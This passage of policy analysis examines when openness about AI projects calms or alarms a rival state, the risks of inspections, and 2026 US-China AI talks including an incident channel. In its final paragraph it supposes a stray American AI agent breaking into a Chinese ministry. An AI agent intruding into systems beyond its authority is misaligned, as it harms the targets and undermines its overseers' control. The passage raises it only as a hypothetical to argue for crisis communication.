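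### When openness calms a rival and when it alarms one

Restraint and treaties both require governments to reveal more about their AI. Whether this makes an attack less likely depends on what the rival already believes and what it discovers.

Suppose China would attack if it thought an American project had more than a 50 percent chance of soon giving the United States a decisive advantage. If it puts the chance at 60 percent, it will attack without openness. Full openness would show it the truth, and if its estimate is sound, it would find the project harmless 40 percent of the time and call off the attack. If China instead puts the chance at 30 percent, it will not attack without openness, but full openness would reveal a real threat 30 percent of the time and lead it to attack. Openness therefore makes an attack less likely when a rival is already frightened enough to launch one, but may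 make an attack more likely when it is not.

If Mazarr is right that Chinese experts don't currently expect a sudden defeat, China is closer to the 30 percent case. Publishing dramatic evidence of American progress could then do harm. Publishing information about the limits of American AI, such as the tasks it still fails at or the years needed to turn a discovery into a weapon, would be less risky if the information was true and China could check it.

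Openness can also change what governments build, although the example treats the American project as fixed. If American leaders knew that China would detect any bid for dominance early, they might not start one. Debs and Monteiro's conclusion that perfectly visible build-ups don't lead to war depends on this effect. Openness works best when inspections begin before a dangerous project does and can detect one while there is still time to bargain. If a government first allows inspections when the project is nearly finished, its rival may learn that it has only weeks left to attack.

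Inspectors who learn how a site's cooling system works, where its backup power is, and which new algorithm the company uses give their government the means to sabotage the site and copy the company's best ideas. Patell and Guest expect that American developers would want to keep such details secret, which would make their promises harder to verify. An inspection limited to one narrow question, such as how many chips a single training run was using, would reveal less.

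### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official diplomacy is far less ambitious than any of these proposals. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes one race between a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, both constrained only by money and physical limits.

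The two governments had at least started talking. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and CNAS notes that they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Some Chinese experts had been asking for such talks. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University, argued that AI safety should be an important topic at high-level meetings because instability caused by AI in one country could quickly spread to others. The best outcome Stokes could imagine for the next summit, in September, was that both sides would call the talks constructive.

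On September 25, after that summit, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The US said both sides had agreed to that term. China said it valued the US's use of the term, but its statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

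The difference in names may be only stylistic. But if China sees the talks as covering AI in general, negotiators could spend years on fraud, deepfakes and industrial standards without discussing the fear that might lead to war, which is that one country will use superintelligence to dominate the other.

An incident channel could still help after something has gone wrong. If a stray American AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry, officials in Washington could warn Beijing at once. Beijing might not believe a bare denial, so it would help if the two governments agreed beforehand to share technical evidence, such as records of the agent's instructions, within a set time. They would also need to practice using the channel, since Chinese officials have sometimes left American calls unanswered during a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina,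 the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defense minister, and China refused.
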